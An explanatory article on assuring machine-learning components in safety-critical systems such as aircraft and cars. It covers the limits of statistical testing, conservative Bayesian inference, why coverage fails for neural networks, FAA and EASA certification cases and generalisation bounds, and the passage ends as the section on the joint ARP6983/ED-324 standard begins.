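# Assuring AI components when testing cannot show their integrity

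## What assurance is, and why testing a learned component is not enough

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence, from evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property, such as safety, security or fitness for the job. It does not guarantee that the system has the property. Engineers do this work for flight controls, railway signalling, reactor shutdown systems and medical devices, where a failure can kill and a regulator wants reasons before anyone switches the system on. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), defines assurance as a compelling case for trustworthiness, and warns that more confidence needs more evidence and costs more.

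Machine learning has added a new kind of component to such systems. A component is a part that does a defined job within a larger system. If it contains a trained model, the component includes both the model and the processing of its inputs and outputs. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

The speed-sign reader in a modern car is an everyday example. A camera takes a picture, some code crops and rescales it, a trained model turns it into a number, and more code passes the number to the dashboard or the speed limiter. Functional testing means running a component on chosen inputs and checking its outputs against the required ones. For example, the manufacturer might test the reader on 10,000 photographs of signs and find that it gets 9,990 right. A driver deciding whether to let the car set its own speed would also want to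 know whether the reader can cope with sleet, whether it will mistake a number on the back of a lorry for a speed limit, and whether the model in this car is the one the manufacturer tested.

Those worries concern integrity, which has two distinct senses. Safety integrity is freedom from faults that could cause harm, such as a tendency to read a worn 30 as an 80. A model can have dangerous faults even if nobody has tampered with it. Security integrity is freedom from unauthorised alteration, such as someone swapping the model file in a workshop or slipping doctored pictures into the training data. A model altered in this way can still pass its test on the 10,000 photographs.

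Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a claim about the system holds in a stated setting. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a safety case. For the sign reader, the top claim might be that it will never cause the car to speed dangerously on public roads in Germany, supported by smaller claims about the camera, the training data, the model and the driver's override. The evidence covers both how the system was built and the finished product. Dstl also recommends looking for evidence against the claim, because a search that finds none was probably not thorough enough.

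### How much testing a billion hours takes

Testing could in principle provide all the evidence an assurance case needs, but it would take too much testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the rule for commercial aircraft that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that none is expected in the combined service life of all aircraft of one type. Together, the aircraft of a modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rule allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

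If a system has run for n hours on test without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it, their best prediction is that it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. To predict even those odds for a billion hours, they would have to test it for a billion hours, which is around 115,000 years. With a thousand copies on test at once, this would still take more than a century.

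The even odds go back to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and they described an observer's beliefs about that rate by a probability distribution with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of data, then gives the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

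R = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 represents an observer with no prior information, and the expression simplifies to t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals 1/2 when the future period is as long as the test (t = t₀), and 1/11 when it is ten times as long.

Stronger confidence could come from a and b in the same formula, which can encode strong beliefs that the observer held before the test. Those beliefs would have to be very strong. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That observer must more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. Rejecting Bayesian reasoning does not help, because the classical calculation requires about three billion failure-free hours to give 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

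Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long a tester would wait to see a single failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114,155 years when testing ten, which is about as many as anyone can afford because the equipment is so expensive. Even testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

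They also ruled out fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improving trend. Using failure data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding just the last bug before reaching the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures are found first, so each repair leaves faults that are harder to find and whose removal improves reliability less.

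The safety target for cars is similar. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby report a widely held view that the public will want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. At 25 miles an hour, that means one fatal accident every 400 million to four billion hours.

None of this sets a universal limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written two decades after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. How far testing can go depends on the system, the budget and the state of general knowledge. By then, fast computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that judges the results is trustworthy.

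### What conventional assurance adds

Aircraft software nonetheless gets certified, and the safety record supports the practice. Testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers first identify hazards and write requirements that remove or contain them. They refine the requirements into specifications and then into code, and they maintain traceability, meaning links that let anyone go from a requirement to the lines that implement it and back. Reviewers check the documents and the code against each other. Testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that those tests exercised.

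People often take coverage for a measure of quality, but its real use is in what it leaves over. Imagine a small shuttle that must brake whenever the gap ahead is shorter than the distance it covers in two seconds, and a program with these two lines:

`if gap < 2 * speed: brake = on`
`if speed > 8: brake = off`

A tester works from the requirement and tries a speed of 5 metres per second with a gap of 4 metres. The brake correctly comes on, but the coverage report shows that the action on the second line never ran. Either a test or a requirement is missing, or somebody added behaviour that nobody asked for. An engineer looks for the requirement behind that line, finds none, and removes the line, even though no test had failed.

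AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of an aerospace industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, identifies two kinds of evidence as the foundation of this approach to assurance. Tests based on requirements support the claim that the software does what it should, while a visible structure in which every part traces to a requirement supports the claim that it does nothing else.

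Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work into three tasks, taken from a scheme called the Overarching Properties that may underlie future American certification:

- **Intent:** show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- **Correctness:** show that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification.
- **Innocuity:** show that any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

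Their example of innocuity is a mathematics library. A program that needs only the trigonometric functions still includes the whole library, so somebody has to show that the rest of it does no harm.

Software needs more assurance work when its failure would be more serious. DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. The benefit of the extra objectives is not obvious, because by the time assurers examine Level A software they expect to find no faults, and would distrust the developer if they found many. The objectives also don't include a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had already complained in 1993 that aviation demanded a tiny probability of failure but accepted evidence that could not establish it.

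### Turning prior confidence into fewer tests

Two decades on, the same two critics helped to supply a justification. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed that assurance work raises the probability that the software contains no relevant faults at all. Write p for that probability and q for the chance that the software, if it does have faults, fails on any one flight. The probability of getting through n flights without a failure is then

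p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as the number of flights, n, grows, but the first does not depend on n. If assurance justifies 99% confidence that there are no faults, the chance of a service life without failures is at least 99%, however long that life is.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) describes avionics with 90% confidence of being fault-free. In the other 10% of cases, they have a 1% chance of failing on each flight. The 90% confidence would arguably satisfy the letter of the rule, but the aircraft would still be unacceptable, so testing has to address the possibility that the avionics have a fault.

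Combining the two kinds of evidence by Bayes' theorem normally requires a full distribution of beliefs about q, which no expert can honestly supply. Strigini and Povyakalo use the worst-case distribution instead. A few tests would have exposed a q close to 1, and a q close to 0 would hardly matter, so the value that gives the worst prediction after a failure-free test lies in between. Their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, assumes that value so that the answer errs on the side of pessimism. The table applies their formula, with Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer in the top row for comparison.

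| Confidence, before testing, that the software is fault-free | Chance of another n hours without failure, after n | Chance of another 10n hours without failure, after n |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% |
| 95% | at least 99% | at least 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the bottom row, which assumes 95% confidence that the assurance worked. At that level, n hours of clean testing make another 10n clean hours likely. They reduce the required testing further by bootstrapping. The billion hours cover the whole fleet's lifetime, but a new type has only a few aircraft flying in its first year, so confidence for perhaps 10⁵ hours is enough. That requires 10⁴ hours of testing, which ten copies could finish in six weeks. The first year's clean operation then counts as evidence for the second year and its larger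 fleet, and the process repeats each year.

In the last column, someone who is 95% sure that the software has no faults is at least 95% sure, before any testing, that it will never fail. Testing raises this worst-case figure only to about 96.4%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the assurance work, and the tests protect against the possibility that the assurers were badly wrong.

The argument therefore depends on the 95% figure, which is uncertain. A clean track record is one source for it, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that n successes in n projects justify only (n + 1)/(n + 2) confidence in the next one if there is no other evidence. Reaching 95% would take 18 fault-free products in a row, and nobody can be certain that past products were fault-free. Rushby and colleagues thought they had the first scientific explanation of how aviation certification works, but they also proposed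 asking certifiers whether the numbers were believable, which implies that no one had yet checked.

The pessimism also needs careful handling. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) states that different predictions have different worst cases, so an assessor cannot work out the worst-case beliefs for one question and reuse them for another. Bootstrapping exposes early passengers to a risk that nobody has fully measured. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports Bishop and colleagues' reply that the practice is inevitable, because any claim of such extreme safety has a real chance of being wrong, and that the sensible course is to limit the exposure while evidence comes in.

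### Where a learned component breaks the argument

The first problem is that learned components lack a full specification. AVSI's report raises the question of how to specify pedestrian recognition, and nobody has a good answer. Developers supply examples instead. According to Dstl, this training data expresses the requirements only partially. It shows that certain pictures are signs for a speed limit of 30, and the model has to work out the rest. Even a hundred thousand pictures do not settle what to do about a sign half covered by a hedge, or one meant for a parallel road. AVSI concluded that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification", since nothing guarantees that it is complete or even representative. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, adds that much of what people want from software is tacit. They never write it down and may not know that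 they want it, so little of it shows up in any data. Without a full specification, there is nothing firm to check against in the intent task.

A learned component also lacks traceability. Engineers can still trace the ordinary code that loads the model and multiplies the numbers, but the component's behaviour comes from its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. There may be millions or billions of weights, and no engineer chose a particular one to meet a particular requirement. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant because neither a network's layers and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that lead back to a requirement.

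Structural coverage fails in a more interesting way, because it seems to succeed. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. A network with three neurons is enough to show it. Suppose training has produced the following replacement for the shuttle's braking program, where max(0, x) means x if x is positive and zero otherwise:

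`h1 = max(0, 2 * speed − gap)`
`h2 = max(0, speed − 8)`
`brake = max(0, h1 − 5 * h2)`

Any result above zero applies the brake. All three neurons call the same small routine for max. That routine contains the only decision in the program, which is whether x is positive.

| | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | h1 | h2 | Brake | Should it brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
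| Test 2 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| In service | 12 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Test 1 runs every line and takes the decision both ways, since x is positive for the first neuron and negative for the second. This one test therefore reaches 100% coverage, and it passes. A stricter tester might require every neuron to produce a value above zero at least once. Test 2 achieves that and also passes. But the shuttle does not brake at 12 metres per second with 10 metres to spare, and it never brakes above about 13.3 metres per second.

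The flaw resembles the stray line in the hand-written program, which also released the brake at speed. Coverage exposed that line because no test had reached it. In the network, the flaw is a weight of 5 where a smaller number would have done no harm, and every test runs all of the network's arithmetic, so there is no unexecuted code for coverage to find. Coverage therefore cannot show innocuity or reveal that the training data held too few fast approaches.

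A learned model's performance also depends on its training data. Engineers expect it to do well on inputs that resemble its training examples, but they also need to know how it behaves on other inputs. Cofer distinguishes generalisation, stability and robustness. Generalisation is the model's ability to perform on inputs it was not trained on, within the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which a component is designed and approved to work. Stability concerns small disturbances to the input. Altering a few pixels, in a way a person cannot see, can completely change a classifier's answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite small stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain.

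When conventional software moves to a new setting, a claim that it is free of faults remains true if the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same, as Strigini and Povyakalo note. A measured success rate does not carry over in this way, because it depends on the mix of inputs in the setting where it was measured. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) quantifies how much value such evidence loses in a worked example for self-driving vehicles. The assessors begin with confidence of 0.8, and 200 failure-free scenarios in a new operating domain raise it to 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises it only to about 0.899, and further evidence from that domain adds almost nothing.

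All these calculations also assume that inputs in service arrive by chance, in roughly the proportions the testers used, but attackers choose their inputs. This matters most for security integrity, because a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and whoever planted it knows the trigger but the testers don't.

Opacity makes these problems harder to fix. A reader can spot the bad weight in the three-neuron network in about a minute. But Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers arrive at the behaviour of learned systems by experiment, which leaves the inner workings without the explanation that an assurance case needs. In 2024 they judged that research linking groups of neurons to recognisable concepts was still some way from providing that explanation.

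These failures all affect p, the confidence in freedom from faults. The sign reader that got 9,990 photographs right is known to make mistakes, so p is zero unless the rest of the car makes those mistakes harmless. When p is zero, the term that did not depend on n disappears, and that term was the reason a short test could support a long prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore warn that systems with learned components may be ineligible for conservative Bayesian inference.

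That may be a little too strong. An assessor can start from a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses as an illustration. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a growing body of work that applies the method, along with staged deployment, to self-driving vehicles. But someone still has to justify the starting belief, and can no longer rely on requirements, traceability and coverage to do so.

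### What testing still does well

A single failed test, if marked correctly, proves that a fault exists, whatever the assessor believed beforehand. Testing can also show that a component meets a modest reliability target. The British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993 did not let assessors assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95% confidence that a component meets that rate, and many components can be tested that much in a few days.

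Testing can show much more for systems that receive inputs rarely and run quickly under test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day in service and runs in a tenth of a second under test needs only 1.32 years of testing to reach the billion-hour range. At one input a month, it needs 16 days. They set the result aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs every second, but many learned components make slow, infrequent decisions.

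A small input space also helps. Cofer notes that testers can cover the operating domain of a simple system at high resolution. The shuttle network has only two inputs, and testing every combination of speeds up to 15 metres per second and gaps up to 50 metres, in steps of 0.1, takes about 76,000 tests. A laptop would run them in moments and find the fault. A camera image has far too many possible values to test this way.

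Tests are also the natural way to compare successive versions. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, considers assistants inside clinical research software, where the supplier of a language model can change its behaviour without any change to the host program. Running a fixed set of questions before and after each update catches many such changes, and a team that skips these tests has no early warning of them. Marking the answers is harder than it used to be, because the same question can produce different wording each time and correctness may have to be judged statistically.

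### Guard the component, or examine it

Engineers have two broad ways to make up for the missing confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure conventionally. The most important of these parts is the runtime guard, a separate mechanism that checks the component during use and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. Requirements, traceability, coverage and a defensible value of p become usable again because they now apply to the guard. A guard suits a drone that is allowed to fly anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone strays, whatever the learned component is doing.

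But many guards have to perceive the world, which is the task engineers needed machine learning for. A guard that checks a car's planned path against a list of nearby pedestrians is only as reliable as the list. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A conventional check on the car's planned movements would have relied on the same faulty classifications and predictions.

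Adding a second, independently developed perception system helps, but less than it would if the two systems' failures were independent. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini explained that the failures are not independent because some inputs are hard for every system.

The second way is the trustworthiness perspective, which gathers evidence about the learned component itself. Developers document where the data came from and whether it covers the operating domain, measure generalisation and stability, inspect the model's internals, or prove mathematically that certain outputs can never occur. This evidence is useful but incomplete. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, techniques that guarantee robustness had scaled only to relatively simple systems by 2024, and robustness is a proxy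 for accurate perception, the property that matters. Cofer advises starting where the demands are lower, with components whose failure would do little harm or whose inputs are few and simple.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, defined by how much an assurance case relies on the quality of the learned part. They prefer cases that rely on it little. That seems right wherever a simple and complete check exists, but often the check covers only some of the cases. A manufacturer could check the sign reader against a stored map of speed limits and ignore any reading above the mapped limit. On most roads that would stop a misread 80 from doing harm. But at roadworks with a temporary limit of 30, on a road mapped at 80, the check would let the same misreading through, and the case for the car's safety would depend on the evidence about the reader.

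## A cruise-altitude neural network and the aviation rules for learned components

The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel depends on the aircraft's weight, the wind and the air temperature, and it changes during the flight as the fuel runs down. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, has developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level that calculates a good altitude and suggests it to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, which is scarce on board, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do it instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as a pathfinder for certifying learned components in the United States.

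Collins picked this function because a poor recommendation would do little harm beyond wasting fuel, and the pilots decide whether to follow it. That puts the function at Level D, the least demanding of the four levels for which DO-178C sets objectives. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a conference panel that the company wanted to test the certification path, not offer a new capability. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), the work with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took more than a year.

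The choice probably made the testing easier too. The algorithm the network replaces can supply the right answer for any combination of inputs, so testers can check as many cases as they have time for. Testers of the speed-sign reader, by contrast, need a person to label every photograph. It is also far easier to specify which weights, winds and temperatures the training data should cover than which pictures it should contain.

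### What the Issue Paper settled

The FAA uses an Issue Paper when existing rules do not say how an applicant can show that something new complies with them. The regulator and the applicant work out an answer for that case and write it down. Collins opened the process with a white paper on three subjects:

- the network's design and intended use, including the operating domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and curated it, and the training procedure, with its tools and parameter choices
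- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory job

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in Issue Paper SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not exempt the network from any of the normal assurance work.

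An Issue Paper of this kind settles how to show compliance but does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that novel machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes if the applicant supplies enough data and analysis. That is a fair conclusion for low-stakes advice, but the case provides little evidence about functions whose wrong answers a pilot cannot ignore.

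The agreement also concerns a network that has stopped learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes "learned" systems, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The agency intends to approve only learned systems at first. Ford described the Collins network as deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Freezing the network helps assurance because the network that flies is the one that testers examined. But a frozen network also repeats its mistakes, and it may still be wrong on inputs that nobody tested.

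### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six engineering characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. The table lists the six as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, with an example of what each could mean for an altitude adviser.

| Characteristic | What it covers | For an altitude adviser |
|---|---|---|
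| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The gap between the network's altitude and the algorithm's |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it recommends for a weight above the permitted maximum |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions in use | The average gap on flights that played no part in training |
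| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | How sure the testers are that the average gap is below 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Whether one extra knot of wind moves the answer by 4,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers all valid input values | Whether it includes light aircraft loads in strong headwinds |

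The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics, and to show with specific evidence that the deployed system meets them. The six characteristics use measurements of the finished model in place of the missing link between requirements and code, and none requires an explanation of individual weights in the network.

### The same regulator's study of a critical function

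In July 2026 the FAA published a study of a much more dangerous function. The agency sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The researchers, who work for General Electric's aerospace and research businesses, assumed that a failure would be catastrophic (Level A) to make the example a hard test of their method.

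The design uses three cameras, each feeding a separate copy of a perception unit. In each unit, an input filter rejects unsuitable images, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The researchers used an existing model and public data from Stanford University. The images come from a flight simulator, where a virtual camera on the right wing of a small Cessna took one picture a second on a single runway. The model's creators shrank each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values. They trained one network for each of four conditions and a fifth on all four. In total, there were 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. The table shows each network's mean squared error (lower is better).

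| Trained on | Tested in the afternoon | In the morning | Under overcast | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Networks trained without night images of the runway performed very badly at night, the failure that data completeness is meant to prevent. But the network trained on all four conditions was still four to six times worse at night than at other times, although it had as many night images as images of any other condition. Covering a condition in the training data therefore does not ensure good performance in it. The error figure also combines a distance and an angle, so an engineer would have to separate the two before comparing the distance error with the width of a runway.

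Paul and colleagues built their safety argument on the Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. For intent, the developers must also show that the training data fits the conditions the system will meet. For correctness, they must test both the trained model and the model as installed on qualification data kept separate from the development data.

Innocuity was the hardest property to argue, because nobody can identify which parts of a network the requirements do not call for. The researchers therefore looked for unwanted effects instead of unwanted parts. Safety engineers list every way the component could contribute to harm and write a requirement to address each one. The list includes ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging a good image. Such a mistake is not a malfunction, since nobody expects the network to be right every time, but it could still steer the aircraft off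 the runway.

No requirement on the network can ensure that such a mistake is caught, because the perception unit has no other information to check its answer against. The study therefore requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The innocuity argument then also depends on equipment outside the learned component.

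However, three copies of a network trained on the same images are likely to make similar mistakes. On a dark runway, all three could be wrong in the same direction and so would not disagree. Paul and colleagues offer the triple arrangement only as a simple example, and they acknowledge that proving a list of failure conditions complete is hard. They also leave open how to assign a failure probability to a network, how to define an unsuitable image for the filter, and how to test whether a dataset is representative. The study clearly lists what engineers would have to prove at Level A, but several items have no accepted method of proof.

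### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote general objectives before approving its first applications, whereas the FAA has drawn lessons from individual applications. EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends conventional development assurance to data and training. Developers take planned, systematic steps to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalises well enough.

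EASA worked out much of this in two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The first, which ended in 2020, used a system that guides landings with a camera. The second used a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting process.

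Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through testing until they are back at the requirements. A learned component adds a second V, because the developers have to verify the trained model before they turn it into aircraft software. The result is a W-shaped process. For the traffic detector, it would run as follows:

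1. Engineers write the component's requirements by the usual aviation methods, such as the distance at which it must detect a light aircraft in haze.
2. They collect, label and process images, and create separate sets for training, validation and testing that match those requirements.
3. They plan the training. This includes the measures of success, the kinds of network to try, the rule for choosing between them, and the computers and software to use.
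4. They train candidate networks, compare them on the validation images, and repeat until they have a best one.
5. They evaluate that single network on the test images, estimate how it will perform on new inputs, and pass the failures they find to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy, and integrate it into the system.
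8. They carry out an independent check that the data met the requirements and that the developers used it correctly throughout.
9. They verify the complete system against the requirements from the first step.

The conversion in step 6 has no close equivalent in ordinary programming. A training computer might store each weight in 32 bits and the aircraft's chip in 8, so the conversion rounds every weight. If the rounding changes the answer on at most 0.1% of inputs, it can raise the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Engineers can measure how often the answer changes, or run the test images again on the aircraft's computer. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the conversion preserve the performance guarantees.

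The guarantees also depend on inputs in flight resembling those in the tests. The second study therefore examined monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs in operation, and ways of combining the network with conventional tracking software. For example, a tracker designed on the assumption that other aircraft move smoothly can discard a single absurd detection.

EASA also asks for explanations that give developers and certifiers enough technical insight to trace faults, and that let pilots understand an output well enough to act on it. Where full insight into a network is impossible, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. Operators must be able to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. Changing the computer that runs the network requires a new analysis of which objectives the change affects, because the earlier certification does not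 carry over automatically.

These objectives first appeared in a concept paper, which had no legal force. EASA gave them a formal role in April 2022, after applicants proposed to put neural networks in aircraft. It issued a special condition, an additional requirement for a novel feature that existing certification rules do not cover adequately. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), or SC-AI-01, is three pages long. In its operative text, EASA asks the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper's guidance chapter and to plan the development accordingly. How many objectives apply depends on the system's type and criticality.

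SC-AI-01 supplements the certification rules for small aeroplanes. EASA identified gaps in those rules on explainability and the assessment of ethical questions, but the special condition also brings in the learning-assurance objectives. It gave applicants a definite list to work through years before the general rules were ready, but not a complete set of accepted methods. Two years later, EASA still described the second edition of its concept paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and was waiting for research and industry standards to fill in the means of compliance.

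### Working out a generalisation bound

EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the inputs used to measure it. The simplest kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory.

Suppose that testers run the traffic detector on n independent images and mark each answer right or wrong. The chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by a margin of ε or more is at most

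e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n), where ln 20 is about 3.0

With 100,000 images, the margin is 0.0039, or about 0.4 percentage points. If the detector got 1% of the test images wrong, the testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1.4%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing the margin to 1 in 100,000 takes about 15 billion images.

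That number is so large partly because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin to a model that got half the images wrong as to one that got nearly all of them right. An exact binomial calculation takes the observed errors into account and gives a much smaller margin when they are rare.

| Method and result | Margin above the observed error rate after 100,000 images | Images needed for a margin of 1 in 100,000 |
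|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, any result | 0.39 percentage points | 15 billion |
| Exact, one error per 1,000 images | 0.018 percentage points | about 27 million |
| Exact, no errors | 0.003 percentage points | about 300,000 |

The figure of 15 billion images comes from using one general-purpose inequality, and a tight bound for a very accurate model can require far fewer. All three rows rest on the same assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

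Hoeffding's margin holds only if the images are independent. Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, and the camera in the GE study took its runway pictures one second apart. If 50 such frames carry as much information as one independent image, 100,000 frames are equivalent to 2,000 independent images, and the margin grows from 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

The testers must also choose the model before they see the test results. If they try 1,000 models on the same images and keep the best one, some of its success will be luck. A valid margin must then hold for all 1,000 models at once, which raises it from 0.39 to 0.70 percentage points. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set.

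The same reasoning explains why developers usually cannot get a useful bound from the training data. Training picks one network from all those its weights could describe. If the runway network takes the 128 grey values as inputs, it has 2,290 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, these allow 2^73,280 different networks. A margin that covers all of them, calculated from the 179,327 training images, is 38 percentage points. The 26,396 test images give a much smaller margin, about 0.75 points, because they played no part in choosing the network. Researchers have more refined ways to measure a network's complexity, but a separate test set is still by far the simplest source of a bound.

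Finally, the test images must have the same mix of conditions as the images in service. The runway network's average error over all its test images is about 6.4, with the four conditions in nearly equal shares. For an operator that flies only at night, the relevant figure is 15.7, and testing on more images in the original mix would not correct the discrepancy.

### From wrong images to failures per flight hour

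Aviation safety targets are expressed in failures per flight hour, while a generalisation bound limits the rate of wrong answers per input. A camera system that processes one image a second handles 3,600 an hour. If it makes no errors on 100,000 independent test images, the exact bound still allows three errors per 100,000 images, or about one wrong answer every nine hours, and Hoeffding's looser bound allows 14 an hour.

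Neither figure is a failure rate, because the effect of a wrong image depends on its context. One wrong image every nine hours might mean isolated errors that the tracking software smooths away or, every 370 hours, a run of 40 wrong images, long enough for an aircraft to leave the runway. The bound covers only the average, which is the same in both cases. To convert it to failures per hour, engineers also need to know how errors cluster, how often the rest of the system catches them, and how often an uncaught error does harm.

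Assuming that every wrong image is catastrophic would avoid those questions. Demonstrating the target of one failure in a billion hours would then take about 11 trillion independent images without an error. At one image a second, that is three billion hours, the same impossible test length that the classical calculation gives for conventional software.

A bound is more useful for the altitude adviser. An error could mean a recommendation that differs from the algorithm's answer by more than 1,000 feet. If testers can show that this happens less than once in 10,000 recommendations, an airline can work out the fuel cost, and pilots can still reject an odd suggestion.

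### Judging the process or the finished model

The American and European regulators both hope to use a standard numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing it together. The standard adopts the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and uses the term "machine learning constituent" for a learned component.

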